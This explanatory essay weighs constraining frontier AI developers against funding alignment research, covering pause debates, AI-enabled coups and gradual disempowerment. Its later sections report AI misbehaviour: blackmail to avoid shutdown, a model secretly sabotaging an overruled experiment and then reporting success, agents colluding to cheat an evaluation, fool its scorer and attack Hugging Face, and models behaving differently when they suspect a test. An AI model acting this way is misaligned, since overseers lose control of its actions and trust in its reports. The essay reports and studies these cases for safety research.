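# Constraining Frontier AI Developers or Funding Alignment Research: Which Reduces AI Risk More

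## The choice between constraining AI developers and funding alignment research

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm, and people who want to reduce that danger disagree about where to direct additional money, political effort and working time. Some would constrain frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others would fund more alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend.

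Writers on AI safety often speak of an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". The EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. According to *What is an alignment tax?*, that cost includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance. "Alignment cost" is a plainer name, and it avoids confusion with taxes that a company owes to a state.

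### What each approach consists of

Developers build a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting a vast set of initially random numbers until the system's output scores well, rather than by writing it line by line. Alignment research exists because a good score doesn't guarantee that the system is pursuing the goals its developers intended. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Paul Christiano (2020) distinguished this problem from incompetence. A system that misreads an X-ray is incompetent, while one that reads it correctly but reports whatever diagnosis its trainers tend to reward is misaligned. Christiano, himself an alignment researcher, thought that competence might improve with time but that the alignment problem would probably persist.

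Funding alignment research means paying for researchers, both inside and outside frontier developers, and for compute, the computation used to train or run AI systems. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work of LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design.

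A constraint is any public measure that limits or burdens frontier developers. A tax lets the company proceed but charges it, for example, for each unit of compute in a training run. Economists would favour a corrective tax, equal to the harm an activity imposes on others, so that whoever causes the harm takes it into account. A licensing requirement forbids the activity until an authority approves it. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes a strict version in which the company would have to argue for its system's safety in at least as much detail as regulators now require for nuclear power or commercial flight, and could not legally proceed until a neutral third party certified that the system met clear standards. Legal duties are looser, letting the company proceed but requiring it, for example, to admit auditors, report accidents, or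 compensate the people it injures.

### Two ways to deal with the alignment cost

Christiano also provided a framework for comparing the two approaches. As LessWrong's *Alignment tax* summarises it, one can make companies and governments willing to bear the alignment tax, or reduce the tax. Reducing it means advancing kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align, or making existing kinds easier to align.

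Suppose, for illustration, that an unaligned model costs $1 billion to build and an equally capable aligned one costs $1.3 billion, so the alignment cost is $300 million. A company that will spend only $100 million extra for safety builds the unaligned model. Alignment research could change that decision by bringing the extra cost below $100 million. A law could also change it by attaching $250 million of expected fines to the unaligned model, which would cut the difference to $50 million. A tax that fell equally on both models would leave the $300 million difference unchanged. It might slow the company down, but that is a separate benefit and needs its own defence.

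The LessWrong entry also describes the two extremes. If alignment requires no sacrifice, no developer has a reason to release an unaligned system. If aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, no ordinary willingness to make sacrifices will help, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The entry says the truth is probably somewhere in between. Where it lies matters a great deal here, because near the second extreme the only constraint worth having is one that stops development.

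Christiano's two-way split omits the work of coping with AI's effects on the world, which his own overview chart includes. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the chart in a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019). It divides the problem into alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects. Policy work therefore has two jobs: helping actors bear the alignment cost and helping society handle the effects of AI. The second job would remain even if research cut the alignment cost to zero.

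### How the dispute developed

Scott Alexander writes in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023 most people in AI safety considered a global pause unlikely and prepared to do alignment research in the middle of a race. He had set out the reasoning in a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the companies capable of shame, then DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand their lead to firms that cared less about safety, and that American rules would not bind China. He also expected the safety community to lose the benefits of its friendship with the companies, which included well-funded safety teams, access to the latest models, and the goodwill of researchers it hoped to recruit. Alexander conceded, however, that when he objected that a deal with China sounded very hard, policy specialists asked him whether it was harder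 than solving alignment, and he had no answer.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, built her reply around that concession. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), she complained that her colleagues met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political obstacles as reasons to give up. By "slowing down" she meant several things, including slower progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until someone could show they were safe.

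Grace first argued that societies often hold back technologies of great economic value out of caution or ethics, listing nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and much of medical research. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is equally good evidence that restraint can last for decades and that it can be a mistake. The nearest parallels to an AI race are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and she acknowledged that these weapons may not be very useful.

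The second argument was about the structure of the race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace changed the game so that building might destroy everyone. Two players own ten units each, and building costs one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. A player's expected results are as follows.

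| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |

In Grace's game, each player's best move is to copy the other, so two players who can see each other holding back have no reason to start racing. Grace says she made up the numbers, and with a low enough chance of disaster the game turns back into an arms race. Mutual restraint also requires both players to believe in the danger. Carlsmith, who makes a similar argument, points out that a player who thinks the risk is imaginary will race whatever others do.

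Another of Grace's models bears directly on alignment research. Each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Grace chose figures that seem to favour racing, giving an unaligned system only a 7% chance of causing catastrophe and assuming that the rival spends nothing on safety. The best strategy was still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because this got the rival halfway to a safe system. She thought the models "probably aren't very good" and claimed only that the case for racing is far from obvious. She concluded that slowing AI was probably a good idea and that people should at least think about it.

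Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the proposal to a mass audience. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the companies kept training larger models. Its signatories also wanted the companies to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and they wanted public money for technical safety research alongside new regulators, audits and liability, though people remember the letter as a demand for constraint.

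In June 2024, forum user sammyboiz (2024) argued in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* that effective altruists ("EAs") were putting their effort in the wrong place. The post gives three reasons. First, much alignment research also makes AI more powerful, a side effect known as capability spillover. Second, outsiders can contribute little because only the frontier developers have the most advanced models. Third, a developer may ignore a safeguard that somebody else has found, since using it takes time and effort. The third reason fits Christiano's division, because making alignment easier does not help if a company is unwilling to do even the reduced amount of work.

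sammyboiz's post is short and offers little evidence, and the replies are better. One commenter denied that alignment had turned out to be hard, arguing that the chatbots of 2024 generally did what people asked, did not resist shutdown and, as far as anyone could tell, did not deceive. Another answered that this too was a reason to favour governance, because alignment needs less help if it is easy. The first commenter accepted that but drew a different lesson, that governance should concentrate on ways to delay AI if alignment is hard and on misuse and war if it is easy.

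Events in 2026 weakened the optimistic side of that exchange. In a September speech at the UN Security Council, Bengio described the behavior of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from leading companies. He said the agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (Mark MacCarthy and David Beier, 2026) stressed that the companies had not yet released the models involved. The harm arose during research and testing, so rules that apply only when a product reaches the public would not have covered it.

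In the same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, changed his mind. He had long argued that a careful company could compete successfully and pull its rivals towards better practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. In November he published principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By the end of that month, people in the field were arguing over whether safety-minded staff should quit the companies, and Vitalik Buterin had joined the dispute with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). By then, Herd and cousin_it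 (2026) had also published a debate, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*

### Four positions

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) puts constraints first, and argues for them much more strongly than she did in 2022. She holds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She thinks even badly designed rules will mostly cause unintended slowness, which is roughly what she wants. This works only if the slowness falls on the dangerous projects, and Alexander worried in 2022 that it would fall on the careful ones.

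Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quoted in 2022, represents the view that alignment comes first. He expected any attempt to slow research through regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Worse, he thought, the attempt would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies. He was arguing against constraint more than for funding alignment, though his argument leaves technical work as the obvious thing to fund. His prediction of hostility looks less accurate now that the head of a frontier developer is drafting principles for legislation. His prediction that regulation would fail may still prove right, since Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, even with the companies asking for it.

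Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, sees constraining developers and funding alignment research as complements. He says safe development depends on three things: "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of capability safely; "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast the danger; and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Safety progress takes time, which restraint provides, so each makes the other more valuable. He wants society to build the capacity for restraint even before it knows whether it will need it, but he rejects the idea that safety researchers should largely abandon technical work to campaign for restraint. He also admits that restraint can backfire by concentrating power, ceding ground to authoritarian states, or creating an overhang, a stock of unused hardware or ideas that allows a sudden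 jump when the slowdown ends.

Others would do neither. The lawyer Preston Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, sees no evidence that AI will destroy humanity, or that total state control would be the right response if it might. He is arguing against the most extreme proposal, and his argument has less force against an audit requirement. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argues that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. This complaint is harder for advocates of constraint to dismiss than Byrne's, because someone can share it and still take the risk entirely seriously. Revell (2026) reported in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* that critics of regulation also warn about lost innovation and competition with China.

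### The decision

Hardly anyone has to choose between a world with only constraints and a world with only alignment research. Both already receive money and effort. A donor with a million dollars, a legislator with one bill to promote or a graduate with a career to begin has to ask what that next unit would add, given what others are already doing. The answer can differ between them. Even sammyboiz, arguing for governance, granted that many effective altruists have their advantage in technical work, and a gifted engineer may be a poor lobbyist. Reaching an answer takes several steps:

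1. Decide which harm to prevent. In one, AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. In another, the systems obey, but ordinary people lose their economic and political influence.
2. Judge what more alignment research would achieve.
3. Work out what a tax on frontier developers should fall on and how high it should be.
4. Predict how competing developers would respond to higher costs.
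5. Decide what licences, audits and legal duties should require.
6. Estimate how much time a constraint would gain, and which activity would escape it.
7. Check that the constraint would not itself give a small group lasting power over everyone else.
8. Ask whether a government could adopt the constraint and enforce it.
9. Divide the next unit of money or work accordingly.

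## Decide which harm must be prevented: loss of control or loss of public power

If alignment research succeeded completely, every AI system would do what the person in charge of it wanted. That would end the danger of loss of control, in which people cannot stop systems that act against their intentions. But a small group could still use obedient AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, which is called power concentration. There could also be public disempowerment, in which ordinary people lose their economic and political influence because institutions no longer need their work or consent, whether or not a small group has gained control.

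Donors who mainly fear loss of control have a direct reason to fund alignment research. The reason is weaker for those who mainly fear a dictatorship backed by obedient AI, and on some arguments they have a reason to oppose the work.

### How obedient AI could leave the public without power

The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
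2. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work.
3. Alignment research succeeds, so the systems obey whoever commands them.
4. Those in command can now run an economy, an administration and an army with few willing helpers.
5. They no longer need the public's consent, and people who object have no strike, tax revolt or mutiny to threaten them with.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how institutions depend on people. In the United States, payment for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. The paper attributes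 some of the growth of democracy to this dependence. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in public education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

Their evidence for the reverse effect comes from "rentier states", whose governments get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Such governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Profits from AI might have the same effect. The comparison is good, though the pattern has exceptions. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, but it had been a democracy for decades before it found any. If AI follows the same pattern, the strength of a country's institutions before the money arrives will matter a great deal.

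The public still has much to lose. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. It also reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Voting does little to protect those people today, so much of their protection comes from being needed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) adds that democracy is a historical exception and depends on unusual conditions that may not last.

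The second step, in which AI replaces people almost everywhere, is the easiest to doubt, because earlier machines created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines automated narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both. But replacing soldiers and officials also takes robots and political permission. The argument requires only that enough jobs disappear for a government to be able to manage without the cooperation of the people still working.

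### The sudden route: a coup with few accomplices

Someone planning a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn the other side. Obedient AI would do much of their work.

Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that an AI-enabled coup closely resembles an AI takeover. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI that seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it. They consider the coup risk comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their report focuses on the seizure of a single country, but the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

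In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) expects governments to rely more and more on AI for protection against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, until every army depends on it. Cotra thinks this dependence would be extremely precarious even without any misalignment, particularly if AI begins to speed up its own development. In June 2026 the leading companies were within a few months of one another. That lead is small at an ordinary pace of development, but it could become decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself.

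The most detailed set of probabilities comes from a single author, nonplus (2026), whose *Paths to extreme power concentration* puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The post appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem has been solved, so it estimates the danger that would remain if alignment research succeeded.

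Heads of government are involved in more than half of that risk. The two routes nonplus considers most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates them lower mainly because the company's own government could notice the growing threat and stop it.

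These numbers rest heavily on judgement. nonplus combined overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Other people's guesses differ greatly. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability of more than 50% that current trends lead to stable autocracy, and relies on a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. The post also says it expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two figures measure different things, since an autocracy can have thousands of people at the top, so averaging them would be misleading.

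The order of nonplus's routes is more useful than the total. It suggests that a constraint on AI companies would directly affect only about a third of the danger. The constraint might also hinder a partnership between a company and a president, but the president's own government would have to enforce it. If it slowed only companies in democracies, it could help an autocracy catch up, which would make one of the two most likely routes even more likely.

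Suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive this century, that people have a 30% chance of losing control of it, and that nonplus's 23% chance of a small group seizing power applies to the other 70% of cases. The total chance of either disaster is then about 46%. Research that cut the chance of losing control from 30% to 20% would lower the total to about 38%. The total falls by less than ten points because a small group would seize power in some of the cases where the research kept AI under control. Political safeguards that cut nonplus's figure from 23% to 13% would lower the total to about 39%. The benefits are nearly equal, so the cheaper option is the better investment. This calculation treats a human dictator and an AI takeover as equally bad, though Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse.

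Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI could overthrow governments by military means, because he thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than people in AI safety suppose. He thinks officials are likely to dismiss takeover scenarios, and that advocates should talk about nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in the armed forces. His doubts make a machine uprising seem less likely, and perhaps a company's coup, but they apply much less to a president, who already commands an army and needs AI only to replace the people who might disobey. Davidson and colleagues think that where evidence of misalignment is thin, the risk of coups may give officials a more convincing reason to slow AI development.

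### The slow route: a loss of influence that nobody planned

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to companies that let AI make decisions faster. This happens without a plot or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Employers must pay minimum wages, social contributions and the cost of safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. People stop training for work that machines may soon do, which leaves employers even more dependent on machines. Governments also come to depend on machines, since a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers risks falling behind one that doesn't.

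In the milder version, people might live well, with shares or a state income, and they could still vote. But politicians would ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, and protest would have less effect on a state that could predict and prevent it. In the harsher version, people would struggle to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses could pay more for them. Rose Hadshar of Forethought similarly warned in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could gain control of the world's main political and economic decisions gradually as well as by a deliberate grab for power.

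Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient to prevent this. An AI that sets prices, another that screens job applicants and a third that drafts regulations could all follow their instructions while the economy and the state drifted away from what people want.

Taxing the profits from AI and giving the money to the public could prevent poverty and still leave the public powerless. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax of this kind but explain how it could backfire. Citizens would come to depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them for its revenue, which would give the state economic leverage over the people who were supposed to control it. Public ownership of AI companies has the same weakness if officials control the shares. A legislator who cares about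 public power therefore has to ask who decides how the money is spent and whether a later government could withhold it.

The authors also propose rules to require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI's ownership of assets. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt such rules may fall behind countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

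Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on voters to notice and object, because companies could use their growing wealth to shape both law and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. That example is less gloomy than they suggest, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. Their stronger point is that voters in those years were still workers and taxpayers whom governments needed.

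In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a hopeful possibility alongside a totalitarian one. Citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Voters would be better informed, but this would help them only as long as politicians had to care what voters thought, which the slow route puts in doubt.

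*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. If these scenarios need steady progress, a constraint that interrupts it would at least postpone them, whereas better alignment might speed up adoption by making AI systems more trustworthy. Still, the evidence for gradual scenarios consists of a plausible mechanism and some history, not any measured loss of human influence to AI. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start measuring that influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

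### The alignment trap

Some critics conclude that safety work itself is dangerous. Dictators have always had to rely on people, who tire, steal, gossip and sometimes refuse orders. An AI system that reliably follows orders does none of these things. Every improvement in control therefore strengthens whoever owns the system. It also makes AI easier to sell, which brings more investment and faster progress. Critics call this the alignment trap. Some of them would keep alignment techniques secret, as many people in the field already want to do with discoveries that make AI more powerful.

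The argument is not enough on its own. Anything that makes a tool more reliable helps its owner, including brakes on a car. Whether that help is regrettable depends on who the owner is and what would happen without it.

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues instead that the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies in the power it would confer, largely regardless of who is in control. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is inexpensive, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but superintelligence would speed up science enough to find it if it exists, and would greatly reduce the skill needed to use it. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Such people do exist, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo showed when it made nerve gas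 in the 1990s. One historian writes that police found enough in the cult's possession to kill over four million people.

An aligned system would refuse the request. Nielsen expects refusals to fail eventually because other people will build systems without them. Armies won't accept a model that withholds dangerous truths, and neither will many open-source groups. Safeguards are also easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. In Nielsen's view, "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal for developers, while an aligned system also needs limits that people must agree on and keep agreeing on.

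Nielsen also argues that alignment research contributed to the race to build superintelligence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that rewards a model for answers people prefer, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

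He compares alignment to an Olympic swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but can be overdeveloped at the expense of swimming. Companies already pay for alignment because it sells products, so he calls it "market-supplied safety". No market pays for preventing the spread of dangerous technologies or for better public institutions. He suggests that people deciding where to put additional effort ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He thinks the latter is nearly always the better contribution.

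This is the most useful part of Nielsen's argument for a donor, because it holds even if recipes for ruin don't exist. Donating to a piece of alignment research achieves little if a company would have paid for it anyway. But addressing one of Nielsen's two fears can worsen the other. If one cultist with a powerful model could kill millions, fewer people should have such models, and those who keep them will have more power over everyone else. Licences have this effect too, so regulation can create power that somebody must keep in check. Nielsen admits he doesn't know the full solution.

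### What alignment could do against a seizure of power

An aligned system doesn't have to obey every order from its users, because its developers can intend it to refuse some. They could train it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including a president or the company's own chief executive. Armed forces that ran on such systems would regain something like a soldier's ability to disobey an unlawful order, and threats and bribes wouldn't work on the systems.

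This safeguard depends on alignment research, because a refusal is little use if clever wording gets round it or the system only appears to have learned it. But the owner decides whether to train the refusal in, and anybody planning a coup would want a version without it. So somebody outside the owner's control has to check what the system has learned, and no single person should be able to change it. The law could require the refusal as well as both of these protections. Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that a court or legislature isn't helpless against an executive that has them.

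Even AI systems that reliably refuse to help seize power illegally would not protect the public in every case. A leader with a loyal majority may be able to change the law first, making the seizure legal. An autocracy will train its systems to protect the regime. The public can also lose power slowly through lawful acts, such as dismissing workers and consulting software, which give an AI system no crime to refuse.

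Defenders of alignment research also answer that without alignment nobody would hold power for long. A dictator whose superintelligence had other aims would soon lose control of it, along with everybody else. Abandoning alignment research would then leave power with the machines instead of returning it to the public. Making a superintelligence serve a single ruler may also be nearly as hard as making it serve everyone. A ruler who orders it to end protests has to trust it to avoid methods that even a dictator would find horrifying. Techniques good enough to secure a lasting tyranny may therefore arrive no earlier than techniques good enough to serve the public.

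This answer is convincing if somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens. It is weaker if a constraint could prevent or delay that, because the public might then avoid both harms. It is also weaker if the concern is ordinary repression. Surveillance, censorship and armed drones require much less capable AI than world domination, and present methods may control such systems well enough for a government's purposes.

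The alignment trap is therefore a good reason to attach conditions to alignment funding, such as preferring researchers who work on refusals that an owner cannot quietly remove, but not to stop the research, at least while the race continues. People who expect AI to obey by default and worry about who will command it should put additional resources into political safeguards instead. Many of those safeguards must bind governments as well as companies, as the table shows.

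| Harm | What more alignment research can reach | What constraints on frontier developers can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The cause itself, if the methods work and developers use them | The timing, and systems whose makers cannot show that they are safe |
| Coup by a company's leaders | Part of it: research can make refusals dependable, but the leaders choose whether to include them | Much of it, through outside audits and rules that stop one person from changing a system alone |
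| Seizure of power by an elected leader | Part of it, if the government's own systems keep the refusals | Little, unless courts and legislatures can enforce the rules against the leader |
| An autocracy overtaking the democracies | Very little, since better control helps whoever uses it | Very little, and constraints that slow only the democracies make it more likely |
| Slow public disempowerment | Very little, since obedient systems can still replace people | Part of it: limits on AI's role gain time, but taxes can leave people dependent on the state |
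| Dangerous technology in many hands | Part of it, until somebody removes the safeguards or builds a system without them | Part of it, by limiting who can obtain the most capable systems, at the price of more power for those who can |

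## Judge what more alignment research would achieve

Alignment research reduces the risk of loss of control only if a developer builds the results into a system that would otherwise have been more dangerous. A donor can test a proposed project with four questions:

1. Does the technique work on today's AI systems?
2. Will it hold for more capable systems?
3. Will developers adopt it?
4. Would somebody have done the work anyway?

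A project has to pass all four tests, so the chances multiply. Suppose a technique has a 60% chance of working now, a 40% chance of holding if it works, and a 50% chance of adoption if it holds. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have developed it in time. The grant then has a 3.6% chance of making a difference. If the technique were certain to work now, that would rise only to 6%. With so much at stake, 6% might still justify the grant, but an impressive result in a paper usually shows only that the technique works now.

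### Does the technique work now?

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained the models o3 and o4-mini not to scheme, meaning to pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method. The researchers wrote a short set of rules that banned covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rules also told the model to refuse a task and report the problem if it could not comply. The researchers trained the models to reason about these rules before acting, then counted covert actions in more than 180 test environments that different researchers had built independently of the training.

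Anthropic worked on another failure, in which its models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In a separate experiment, they used documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well.

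| Training | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against scheming (OpenAI) | Covert actions by o3 in tests | 13% | 0.4% |
| Rules against scheming | Covert actions by o4-mini in tests | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Rules against scheming | Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Examples of resisting temptation (Kutasov and colleagues) | Harmful choices by Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 15% |
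| Examples that also give reasons | Harmful choices by Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents and stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The table omits Anthropic's best result. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training the model on a small set of these worked as well as training it on a set of imitation tests 28 times larger, even though the conversations looked nothing like the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass one test.

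OpenAI's figures warrant more caution because deception in ordinary conversations, the most realistic measure, fell by only about half, while covert actions in the artificial tests fell about thirtyfold. OpenAI warns that the two measures are not directly comparable and does not fully understand the gap. One possible reason is that models recognise tests. A model schemed more when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and less when they inserted such thoughts. The training had also made the models better at noticing tests, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested.

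A technique can also work on average and fail in a particular training run. Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, in the hope that the behaviour will not spread to other settings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that it spread anyway in at least one run. A newer variant, which first trains the model on documents covering many kinds of misalignment, prevented the spread in every run, but each narrower set of documents failed at least once. Since a developer may train its largest model only once, occasional failure is a serious weakness.

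Fixing blackmail did not fix all other misbehavior. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies in simulated workplaces to look for new failures. In one simulation, an AI agent objects to an experiment at an AI company and the project's leader overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and then reported success. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in five of 20 but told the team each time. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to provoke particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test, so a model that suspects a test does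 not always behave better.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skill with ExploitGym. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

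Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what happened next and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, an agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on July 8, inside a system OpenAI used to distribute software packages. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and they soon found a way to work out the flag for any task.

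About 1,200 agents used the board. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and reasoned that an automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days working together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most often to find out how the scorer worked. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the flag, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

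In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked commands, appearing to run one while running another. Greenblatt says these were easily noticed trials, and that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical".

Cotra (2026), another of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months earlier, the typical public case was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, this incident seemed to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She notes that the investigators found so much because these agents were not trying very hard to hide what they were doing.

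OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces part of the behaviour to OpenAI's own training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating of this kind increased during the training that produced the main model in the attack. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

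The break-in does not prove that the training methods in the table fail, because most of the agents ran on an internal research model without the protections OpenAI gives its customers. But a company can run a successful study on reducing deception while the rest of its training rewards cheating, so an alignment technique has to keep working despite everything else the developer does to the model.

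### Will it hold for more capable systems?

No experiment can directly show what more alignment research would achieve, because the systems that matter most do not exist yet. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Discouragingly, OpenAI researchers found that during training to increase their abilities, o3 and later models reasoned more and more about how they were being graded or watched. If this trend continues, tests will reveal less about the models that most need testing.

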